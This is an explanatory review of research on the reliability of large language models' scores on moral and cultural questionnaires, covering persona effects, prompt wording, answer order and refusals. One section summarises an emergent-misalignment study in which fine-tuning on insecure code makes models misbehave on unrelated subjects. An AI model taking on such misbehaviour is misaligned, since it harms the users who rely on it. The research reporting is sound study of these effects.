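In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models, each playing 100 invented characters. Most of the character descriptions are one sentence long and don't mention morality, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each model was given one item at a time and answered it ten times in each role, at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 answers per model.

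The researchers computed two measures from these answers. Robustness is about one persona answering the same item again. They took the standard deviation of the ten ratings, averaged it over all 3,000 combinations of persona and item, and divided 1 by the result:

robustness = 1 / (average spread of one persona's repeated answers)

Susceptibility measures how much ratings vary between personas. It is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' mean ratings on an item, averaged over the 30 items. Each persona's mean comes from ten ratings of the item.

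Suppose three personas average 1, 3 and 5 on an item. Their mean is 3, the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, and the spread is √(8/3) = 1.63. The spread is 0 when all personas have the same average, and it reaches its maximum of 2.5 when half always answer 0 and the other half always answer 5.

The table shows eight of the 15 models. The second column is 1 divided by the robustness.

| Model | Robustness | Average spread of repeated answers | Susceptibility |
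|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness varied 33-fold, mostly by the model's maker. Both Claude models scored above 90, the Gemini and GPT models between about 10 and 28, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models below 5. Dividing by the spread exaggerates these differences, because the spreads themselves differ by at most 0.3 points on a six-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's spread of 0.01 would result if about one in every 34 sets of ten answers contained a single answer one point off and all the other sets were unanimous.

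Robustness here measures only how consistently a model answers when the identical prompt is repeated. A robust model still changes its answers with the persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5's susceptibility to personas was close to the average of the 15 models (0.78), and switching personas moved its ratings about 80 times as much as repeating the question did. Across the 15 models, robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

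Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. Costa and colleagues name Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. In their table, GPT-4o Mini scores 0.004 lower, far less than the standard error of either score, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini 2.5 Flash's top position is also a little uncertain, because its score may rest on a somewhat different set of personas. It had by far the most replies without a readable rating (1,924), and the researchers dropped any persona that still lacked one after further attempts.

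### What a character changes

Costa and colleagues also print the scores for three personas that shifted the answers a great deal. The figures are averages over the models.

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist about when to celebrate Christmas | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
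| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

In the first row, which is new evidence about default answers, care and fairness average 1.92 points more than the three binding foundations. That gap is wider than the 1.56 for American liberals in the stereotype study. The four models that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested had a gap of about 0.5. GPT-4o Mini was in that study too, and its gap here is 1.7, so different prompts may explain part of the conflict.

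The persona in the second row is described only as a traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas belongs in December. From this alone, the models produced scores of 4.58 for authority and 4.40 for purity, while the conservatives in the stereotype study averaged 3.23 and 3.03. Nobody has given the questionnaire to real people with strict views about Christmas, who may be more traditional than the average conservative.

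Personas changed scores most on the binding foundations. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was 0.98 for purity, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.86 for authority, compared with 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness. This may be partly because care and fairness scores are already close to the maximum of 5, which leaves little room for a persona to raise them.

Although some characters produced extreme scores, the 100 characters as a group varied less than real people do. In Graham and colleagues' data, the standard deviation among liberals averages 0.90 over the two halves of the five foundation scores, and ratings of single items vary at least as much, on average, as these combined scores. In 13 of the 15 models, the characters, who include a Pakistani business graduate, a Deaf teenager and a 70-year-old veteran, disagreed less than American liberals do among themselves. The comparison is slightly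 unfair to the models because human scores include careless answers, while averaging ten ratings removes most of that noise from the models' scores.

### Whether training explains the two measures

Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, and susceptibility on pre-training, the initial training on text. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while model size made no consistent difference. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but this effect was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that all models learn similar associations between characters and morals from similar text, and that each company's post-training then determines how steadily a model expresses them.

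This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Companies also choose their own training text and model designs, so differences between families could come from those choices rather than from post-training. A sample of 15 models in six families is also too small to rule out a family effect on susceptibility. Sorting the models into families at random would account for about 36% of the variation on average, and 54% is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

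The low robustness scores may also have little to do with training. At a temperature of 0.1, a model rarely gives its second-choice rating unless that rating is nearly as probable as the first. For two neighbouring ratings to produce a spread of 0.31, the second must be about 80% as probable as the first at a temperature of 1. This seems unlikely to have been typical of 3,000 combinations of persona and item. Some of the variation in the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama answers probably came from something else, such as hidden reasoning before the answer or differences between the servers that ran the models.

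A better test is to train a model further and measure it again. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to write insecure code and another to write secure code, and gave all the versions the same 100 personas and 30 items.

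Training on insecure code lowered robustness by 75% on average and raised susceptibility by 70%. Training on secure code also lowered robustness, by 60%. This supports the first half of the inference, since further training can change robustness greatly even when the examples are harmless. The second half looks weaker, because the most susceptible of the original 15 models scored 57% higher than the least susceptible, and one round of fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by more than that.

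Ordinary post-training may leave susceptibility roughly as it was after pre-training. When Costa and Vicente repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a personality questionnaire, training on secure code raised susceptibility by only 1%, compared with 88% for insecure code. But Ziaei found that the first stage of post-training roughly halved the variation among simulated survey respondents in Llama 3.1 70B. His result is inconclusive because his measure mixes differences between personas with randomness in each persona's answers. Measuring the two separately in several base models and their post-trained versions would settle the question.

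### All-or-nothing answers

The rise in susceptibility did not mean that the misaligned models portrayed characters in more detail, because susceptibility can also rise when characters become cruder and their answers more extreme. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale, 0 or 5, rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. If half the personas average 2 on an item and the other half average 4, the spread between them is 1. If the same personas now answer 0 and 5, the spread is 2.5, although the model still distinguishes only the same two groups.

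When a persona's ten ratings were not unanimous, they mostly varied by a single point in the models trained on secure code. In the models trained on insecure code, they varied by two points or more in 49% to 74% of such cases, depending on the model.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a decline in a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. To test whether harmful training instead makes a model play a villain, they asked three of the original models to play eight toxic characters, including a cult lieutenant and a vindictive gossip columnist. These roles lowered the care and fairness scores. When the models trained on insecure code were given no persona, their care and fairness scores stayed high and their other scores mostly rose, a pattern that does not resemble any of the eight characters.

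General loss of ability is not a good explanation either. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same kind of numerical answer. Other harmful training sets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports) had weaker effects on two Qwen models. Susceptibility rose by 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small relative to their standard errors. Robustness fell more clearly, by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

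### Occupations and cultural profiles

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open-weight models the ten questions behind the cultural map and told them to answer as "an average human being working as" one of 234 occupations, from accountant to wildlife biologist. Averaged over the models, the answers for most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Protestant Europe. A country prompt brought GPT-4o very close to Jordan, but no occupation brought the five models close to the average African or Islamic country.

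Within that smaller area, the occupational personas followed familiar stereotypes. Designers, therapists and community organizers scored high on self-expression. Auditors, insurers and intelligence analysts were more secular and somewhat less self-expressive, which put them nearest to the Confucian countries. Police officers, judges and military officers moved towards the centre of the map, and pastors moved sharply towards traditional values.

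An auditor persona falls near the Confucian countries because its answers are secular, not because they are specifically Chinese. The study has no survey answers from real auditors or pastors, so although real pastors are quite likely more religious than real auditors, the size of the difference between the personas could be badly wrong.

In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) built personas from values instead of jobs. They chose ten traits that the WVS covers, including religiosity, national pride, trust and happiness, and divided each into levels, which combine into 93,312 possible profiles. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, wrote a name, country, occupation and short biography for each profile and answered questionnaires in each role.

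The characters spread over a much wider area of the cultural map than countries do. This is expected of individuals, but it is also partly because the descriptions state each character's trust, happiness and national pride, which the map's questions also cover. Greco and colleagues then grouped the characters by continent, education and whether they lived in a city, and compared their answers to 36 WVS questions with those of real people in the same groups. The average match was 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

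That figure is hard to interpret. The set contains every combination of traits equally often, however rare it is among real people, and more than a third of the characters are urban, university-educated Europeans. A broad mix of answers could match many populations fairly well, so the study would need to show that characters from urban Asia match urban Asians better than they match, for example, rural South Americans.

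On the MFQ-2, the traits affected loyalty, authority and purity much more than care, equality and proportionality. National pride was the best predictor of a character's loyalty score, and religiosity was the best predictor of purity. Greco and colleagues describe care and equality as nearly unaffected by culture. But most of the ten traits concern religion, nation, tradition and trust, which are closer to loyalty, authority and purity. Adding traits such as kindness to strangers might have produced a different result.

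### Giving a model a moral value

A persona can also consist of a single moral commitment. Yuan and colleagues used such personas to move models' scores on the Political Compass Test, in a study presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. They first showed the models a questionnaire in which every item about one value was answered "agree" or every one was answered "disagree".

The study also gave the model three different roles: giving its own opinion after adopting the value, predicting the answers of somebody who held the value, and choosing positions as a political strategist to attract such a voter. The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the greatest overall benefit. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarian positions. The first row is based on 60 people,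 half of whom mostly endorsed utilitarian choices and half mostly rejected them.

| Respondents | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 1.86 |
| Models giving their own opinion | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Models predicting somebody else | 2.81 | 2.82 |
| Models trying to attract a voter | 3.50 | 4.60 |

The models moved in the same direction as people. When giving their own opinion, they moved about as far as people on the social axis. On the economic axis they moved three times as far. Some exaggeration is expected, because the models adopted or rejected every utilitarian item while the people only leaned one way. But that cannot explain why the shift grew when the model was predicting another person's views or trying to win over a voter, since the completed questionnaire was the same. Yuan and colleagues did not compare models with people in this way for the five moral foundations.

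For all five foundations, telling the model only that it strongly endorsed or rejected the foundation produced more total movement on the compass than giving it the completed questionnaire. For loyalty, the total was 9.0 points rather than 6.2. A bare label doesn't include the questionnaire's detail about what the value involves, so the model has to rely on whatever it associates with the word.

### Political labels and caricature

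Political personas better test whether models reproduce a group or a caricature of it, because thousands of liberals and conservatives have answered the MFQ. In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Münker told 12 open-weight models to answer as a politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative person. He collected 50 completed questionnaires for each combination of model and persona and compared the averages with those of anonymous volunteers, Americans and South Koreans.

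In Münker's table, models in the liberal role differed from real liberals by 0.67 points per foundation, averaged over the three samples, while models in the conservative role differed from real conservatives by 0.97. Models told to be moderate differed from real conservatives by only 0.64, so they matched conservatives better than models in the conservative role did. Ten of the 12 models showed this pattern when compared with the anonymous volunteers.

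The conservative role was inaccurate mainly because its scores were too high. In five models, the pattern of distances fits a persona that outscored liberals, moderates and conservatives on all five foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues later found the same problem in other models. Abdulhai and colleagues had also suspected that their conservative persona was a caricature, but one that cared too little about fairness. Münker's example prompt may have added to the problem, because it offers ratings from 0 to 5 but then limits the reply to a number from 1 to 5. That does not explain why the conservative role was affected more than the liberal one.

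Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, measured exaggeration more directly. They began from a known habit of human judgment, which is to picture a group by what sets it apart. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so red hair comes to mind as typically Irish. Stereotypes of this kind contain some truth but overstate it. Jeoung and colleagues express the overstatement as a number, γ:

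predicted average = real average + γ · (real average − other group's real average)

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point question and Democrats average 3, a model with γ = 0 predicts those averages exactly. At γ = 0.5, it predicts 6 and 2, which doubles the gap between the parties.

On questions from a long-running American election survey, about subjects such as health insurance and defence spending, each of the six models had an average γ between 0.59 and 1.66. People who answered the same questions about the two parties averaged 0.44. All six models therefore exaggerated more than people did on average, although the figures varied widely from question to question.

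On the MFQ, the models' averages were lower, ranging from −0.33 for the small Llama 3 8B to 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B. Jeoung and colleagues had no human predictions to compare these with, but the stereotype study by Graham and colleagues provides a rough substitute. Its volunteers about doubled the real differences when they imitated the two groups. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.5 or 0.7, depending on whether one uses the averages in the paper's table or in its text. Only Qwen clearly exaggerated more than people did. GPT-4 (0.60) was about level with them, and the other four models exaggerated less.

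The models' caricatures of moral outlooks may be no more exaggerated than people's, but people exaggerate a lot. The "typical" partisans the volunteers imagined were further apart than the real liberals and conservatives at the extreme ends of the scale. Text about politics is full of such portraits, often written by opponents, and a model could learn the exaggeration directly from it.

Explaining the bias to models and asking them to revise their first answers can help. Jeoung and colleagues tested this using an index that is high when a model strongly associates a rating with one party even though few of that party's members choose it. On the MFQ, GPT-4's index fell from 157 to 18, compared with 23 for real respondents. Llama 3 8B's index started at 19 and barely changed. A lower index does not necessarily mean that the revised answers are closer to the party's real averages, because the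 index can also fall when a model makes the two parties too similar.

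## How wording, tone, answer order and refusals change the scores

A model's answers should change when a prompt assigns it a persona or country, but not when the tone is friendlier, the options are listed in reverse or the question follows a chat about chess, because none of these changes the question's meaning. A score is unreliable if such changes shift it by as much as the differences researchers want to measure.

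A test must be reliable to be valid, though a perfectly consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at most 0.71 with a measure of behaviour. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* notes that psychological tests assume stable traits, and that models' sensitivity to prompts and context makes this assumption harder to support.

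### Noise in the cultural map questions

Nguyen and Ahmad measured this sensitivity for the ten cultural map questions and the twelve models they tried to place on the map. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt but a different random seed, a number that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. The seed spread is the standard deviation of those ten answers.

They also asked each question under 30 different instructions, which combined the ten descriptions of the respondent from the earlier GPT study with three tones. The neutral tone only told the model that it was responding to a survey question. The friendly one included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively". The standard deviation across the 30 instructions is the prompt spread. Nguyen and Ahmad then compared both with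 the differences between models:

noise ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / standard deviation of the models' average answers

For example, Phi-3 Mini rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings had a seed spread of 1.40 and a prompt spread of 1.51. The twelve models' averages on that question had a standard deviation of 2.16, so the ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35. Of the 117 model-question pairs for which the ratio could be computed, 49 had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The table shows seven of the models.

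| Model | Median ratio | Highest ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 1.78 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.57 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 3.16 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT 7B | 0.93 | 5.56 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 2.34 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 1.65 | 2.58 | 9 of 10 |

Claude's ratios are minimums because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its seed spread as zero for every question. The contrast between the two OpenAI models is harder to explain, because the researchers tested both in the same way. They suggest that GPT-4o may vary its phrasing more, which their software could read as different ratings, but they have no direct evidence for this. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Rupprecht and colleagues found that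 larger models were generally more robust on WVS questions, although every model they tested was sensitive to paraphrases and the order of the options.

A low ratio is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen2.5 3B gave the same answer to seven of the ten questions whatever the seed or instruction, and a model that always picked the same option would get a ratio of zero. GPT-4o mini is also among the steadiest models, and its answers were the farthest from the average country's.

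### What the ratio can and cannot show

The ratio compares noise with the spread between models, not between countries. A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably distinguish a model from the others, but it doesn't refute the finding that the models share a lean towards self-expression. If all twelve models gave nearly the same tolerant answer to a question, the spread would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, even though the shared answer was clear. The spread also depends on which models are in the study, so adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio for all the rest.

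Adding the two spreads also overstates the noise. Independent sources of variation partly cancel, so statisticians usually combine them by squaring each spread, adding the squares and taking the square root. For Phi-3 Mini, that gives √(1.40² + 1.51²) = 2.06, and the ratio falls from 1.35 to 0.95. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the sum as an upper bound. With the square-root formula, fewer of the 49 ratios would exceed 1, but about three quarters still would, so the conclusion would change little.

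The effect of tone is easier to interpret because it is measured in units of the map. Switching from the neutral tone to another moved Mistral by up to 2.4 units and Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values. The neutral tone therefore didn't cause the general lean towards these values, but it could easily account for the distance between any one model and Finland.

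Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about homosexuality show that a fairly low ratio (0.57) can hide frequent changes. Under 25 of the other 29 instructions, its rating differed from the reference, which is the rating it gave as "an average human being". Most of these changes must have been small, because the prompt spread was 1.23 points. Nguyen and Ahmad are wrong to call the reference the model's most common answer. It appeared only five times in 30, and if no rating had appeared more often, there would have been at least six different ratings, with a standard deviation of at least 1.7 rather than the observed 1.23. A researcher who had used only the reference instruction would have reported a rating that most of the other instructions did not produce.

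### Refusals

Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute such refusals to safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid taking sides on contested subjects. Cultures also differ most on these subjects, so a model trained this way is most likely to decline the questions that best separate countries on the map. More effective training therefore makes a values survey less informative about the model.

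Safety training explains Llama's refusals better than AceGPT's. AceGPT declined the question about national pride, but it also gave a usable answer about happiness under only six of the 30 instructions and about respect for authority under only 15, and neither subject is especially sensitive. Nguyen and Ahmad counted any reply without a readable answer as a refusal, so in some of these cases a small model may have failed to follow the format, or reasonably replied that it has no nationality and no feelings to rate.

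A missing answer must not count as a stable one, whatever the cause. Llama gave no ratings on abortion, so it would appear perfectly consistent if a researcher's software recorded the missing spread as zero. Nguyen and Ahmad treat the spread as undefined and leave out such pairs of model and question, which is why they have 117 ratios instead of 120. Partial refusals are harder to handle. AceGPT rated the importance of God under only four instructions and gave the same rating each time, so its spread across prompts is zero. But when the researchers repeated one instruction with different seeds, its five usable answers had a standard deviation of 4.67, close to the maximum possible on a ten-point scale.

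Partial refusals can also bias an average. Mistral gave a usable rating of abortion under 18 of the 30 instructions. If it tended to refuse under the instructions that would have produced its most restrictive answers, the average of those 18 ratings would make it look more permissive than it is.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often declined the official wording, which asks how important God is. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the official wording, the question's median ratio fell to 0.95 and abortion became the noisiest question.

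### The format of the answers

The noise ratio has no human baseline, so it can't show whether trivial changes matter on the scale of real cultural differences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the two in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's surveys that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

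That benchmark is about a third of a point on a four-point scale, which is low because it compares national averages rather than individuals. It is still the right benchmark for judging which country a model resembles, and the result means that reversing the order of the options could change which country is nearest.

Leaving out a neutral option can make a model express a preference it otherwise wouldn't. Mazeika and colleagues had used questions that required a choice, and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices may still reveal a tendency that matters when a model has to choose, but they don't show that it values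 some lives more than others. The same doubt applies to the forced choices between Schwartz's values and between scenes of wrongdoing.

Khan and colleagues also varied the format of a less direct test, in which GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values and the five models rated their preference between the applicants. When the models had to give reasons before the rating, their average preference shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 for letters that stressed long-term or short-term goals, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Asking for reasons is a bigger change than reversing a list, and a considered answer may be a better guide to a model's views than a quick one. Still, a researcher who asks for reasons first and one who doesn't could report different values for the same model.

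In another experiment, the models answered as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Instructions that the researchers optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap comes from comparing single answers with national averages. Newer models that estimated percentages for a named country did much better on the cultural map. Khan and colleagues caution that their work doesn't show that cultural alignment tests are "fundamentally invalid".

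### The order of the answers

The largest order effect comes from GPT-3.5, an early model that Abdulhai and colleagues called DaVinci3. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), it completed a moral foundations survey about 1,000 times. The survey first asked for the respondent's politics on a seven-point scale, and GPT-3.5 almost always picked the last option listed. It called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of the runs, and strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the options.

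This result shows why repetition is a poor test of reliability. At a temperature of 1, nearly all of a thousand runs gave the same answer, even though that answer depended entirely on its position. The robustness scores for models playing invented characters have the same weakness.

The moral foundations scores changed much less than the political label did. The table compares them with the scores of people who answered the same kind of relevance questions. The last column is again the average for care and fairness minus the average for the other three foundations.

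| Respondents | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, "strongly liberal" | 4.02 | 4.33 | 2.10 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 1.40 |
| GPT-3.5, "strongly conservative" | 3.84 | 4.26 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.07 | 1.17 |
| Human liberals | 3.93 | 4.04 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 2.19 |
| Human moderates | 3.68 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| Human conservatives | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 0.55 |

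Park and colleagues describe both profiles as right-leaning because even the self-declared liberal runs were nearer, by summed distance, to human conservatives (2.92) than to liberals (3.34). But those runs match human moderates almost exactly, which suggests that "moderate" is a better description. The two GPT-3.5 profiles differ slightly, probably because the model kept its ratings consistent with its earlier answer in the conversation, giving slightly more liberal ratings after calling itself liberal. The researchers reversed only the political question, so nobody knows how far the foundation scores would have moved if they had also reversed the scales for care or purity.

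Some answers stay the same when the options are reversed. Park and colleagues tested nine near-unanimous answers from several psychology experiments, and six still appeared in at least 90% of runs after the order changed. GPT-3.5 always answered that it was wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, and nearly always did so with the options reversed. It gave the same answer even when told to respond as people of various ages, races and religions. But when asked about a company chairman whose decision happened to help others, it answered "a lot of praise" in 99% of runs with the original order and "no praise" in 96% with the order reversed.

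### Yes and no in newer models

Newer models still have biases of this kind, but in subtler forms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, with several models run at more than one level of reasoning. If a model has a settled view and answers yes to "do you approve?", it should answer no to "do you oppose?".

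Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and 20% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. It supports the action in 30% of its answers to the first question and 80% of its answers to the second. The difference, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, measures its bias towards the word "no". The sum minus one, 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, estimates its actual view, which here is slight support.

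That pull could come from the word "no" or from its position, because "no" is usually printed last. Huang tested this by also printing "no" first. To separate the word from the verdict it expresses, he replaced yes and no with labels such as A and B and varied which label meant yes. Any remaining pull was towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so a model would lean towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed. The table shows three models with reasoning switched off. Negative numbers are pulls towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

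| Model | Pull with "yes" printed first | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly every question on which it was close to undecided, and putting "no" first would have reduced this pull only from −0.91 to −0.49. Luna looks unbiased in the first column but had the strongest pull towards affirming of any model in the study. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, "yes" always affirms, so a pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel out. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall pull by 0.70, but in Sonnet 4.6 the most intensive setting almost removed the effect of position and left the effect of the word.

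These biases were largest where a model was nearly undecided. When it clearly favoured one course of action, it gave the same verdict on both forms of the question. The biases therefore do less damage on questions where models have strong defaults, but they make close calls untrustworthy. The choice of questionnaire also matters. The MFQ and PVQ use graded ratings, which Huang found far more consistent than yes-or-no answers, while the map's question about trust has only two options.

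### Unrelated conversations

The text before a question and the format of the question can change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the PVQ after short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. They also presented the items as code or after a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music. For each context, they repeated the questionnaire with 50 different orders of the answer options. The conversations and text formats significantly changed the scores for all ten of Schwartz's values, and the music paragraphs did so for all but power. For example, presenting the items as C++ code instead of chat lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction.

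Statistical significance doesn't show that the changes were large, since 50 repetitions can detect quite small ones. A follow-up on 21 models, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), gives a better sense of size. The researchers ranked each model's ten values after it had exchanged a few messages on each of five topics other than its values, then correlated the rankings. With no persona, the average correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen 72B, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version. People's own rankings, compared over years rather than a few messages, correlated at 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and at 0.59 between 20 and 28.

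Values were less stable when models played characters from Tolkien's books. The researchers ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the order stayed the same after different conversations. The best model's correlation was 0.43, and in a similar run it fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. The characters' values became more alike as the conversation went on. These models are old, and newer ones may hold a role better. But most published scores still come from a question asked at the very start of a conversation, which is not how people usually encounter a chatbot's values.

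### When averaging helps

Averaging over many wordings can reduce the noise from any single prompt. If the errors from different wordings are independent, averaging *n* of them divides their spread by √n. Phi-3 Mini's prompt spread of 1.51 would then leave an uncertainty of 1.51 / √30 = 0.28 in its average over 30 instructions, about an eighth of the spread between models. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio describes single answers, so it understates the reliability of studies that average many.

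Huang provides the best evidence that averaging across question formats can recover something real about a model's views. He had the models rate each dilemma's two courses of action in 24 forms, which varied the length and direction of the scale, the wording, and whether the question was put positively or negatively. Estimates from different forms typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. He then asked the models to state a decision in their own words, without giving them options, and had other models classify the replies. The tested models committed to a decision in 97.5% of cases. These decisions typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the averaged ratings, so the two methods largely agreed on each model's views despite their different formats.

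However, averaging removes only effects that vary across the responses being averaged. Each of Nguyen and Ahmad's map positions was an average over ten descriptions of the respondent, but all ten shared a tone, and changing the tone still moved Mistral by 2.4 units. In the experiments with unrelated conversations, averaging over 50 answer orders left the effect of the conversation intact. Printing yes and no in both orders does not correct a tendency to answer yes.

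An average can also be meaningless. Combining GPT-3.5's political answers from the two answer orders would produce a set that is about half strongly conservative and half strongly liberal. The average would be moderate, an answer the model almost never gave. Reporting the spread along with the average would show this.

An average over several wordings is a reliable score when the wordings ask the same question, vary every likely source of bias in both directions, and produce answers that cluster around one value with few refusals. Averaging a model's own views with its estimates of what most people think measures neither. The PVQ profiles that Huang, Qin and colleagues averaged over five wordings and many item orders meet more of these conditions than a map position based on one tone and one order of options.

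## Whether the scores match what models do

A reliable score can still be unrelated to how a model behaves outside the questionnaire. Researchers check by comparing scores with the same model's judgments of concrete cases, choices between actions, written answers and conduct in simple tasks. The match is usually weak to moderate, and it tends to weaken as the format of the task becomes less like the questionnaire's. People's answers also predict their behaviour imperfectly, so the size of the gap between a model's scores and its behaviour means little without the same comparison for people.

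### Principles and concrete cases

The closest comparison is between a model's ratings of general moral principles and its ratings of particular scenes of wrongdoing, since both are moral ratings. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce valid results. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument, compared with people, but the principles they endorsed on the MFQ conflicted with their ratings of the vignettes, which Nunes and colleagues call hypocrisy.

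"Hypocrite" is too strong a word for what the study measured. A hypocrite breaks a rule that he preaches, whereas these models only judged other people, first in general terms and then in particular cases. Some mismatch between the two is also normal in humans. If people's loyalty scores on the two instruments correlated at 0.4, someone two standard deviations above average on the MFQ would typically be only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average on the vignettes. A model with the same two scores might look contradictory, but it would fit the human pattern. Blumenau and Lauderdale's surveys suggest that the link may be loose in humans, since liberals and conservatives disagree much less about concrete violations than about principles.

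### Stated values and chosen actions

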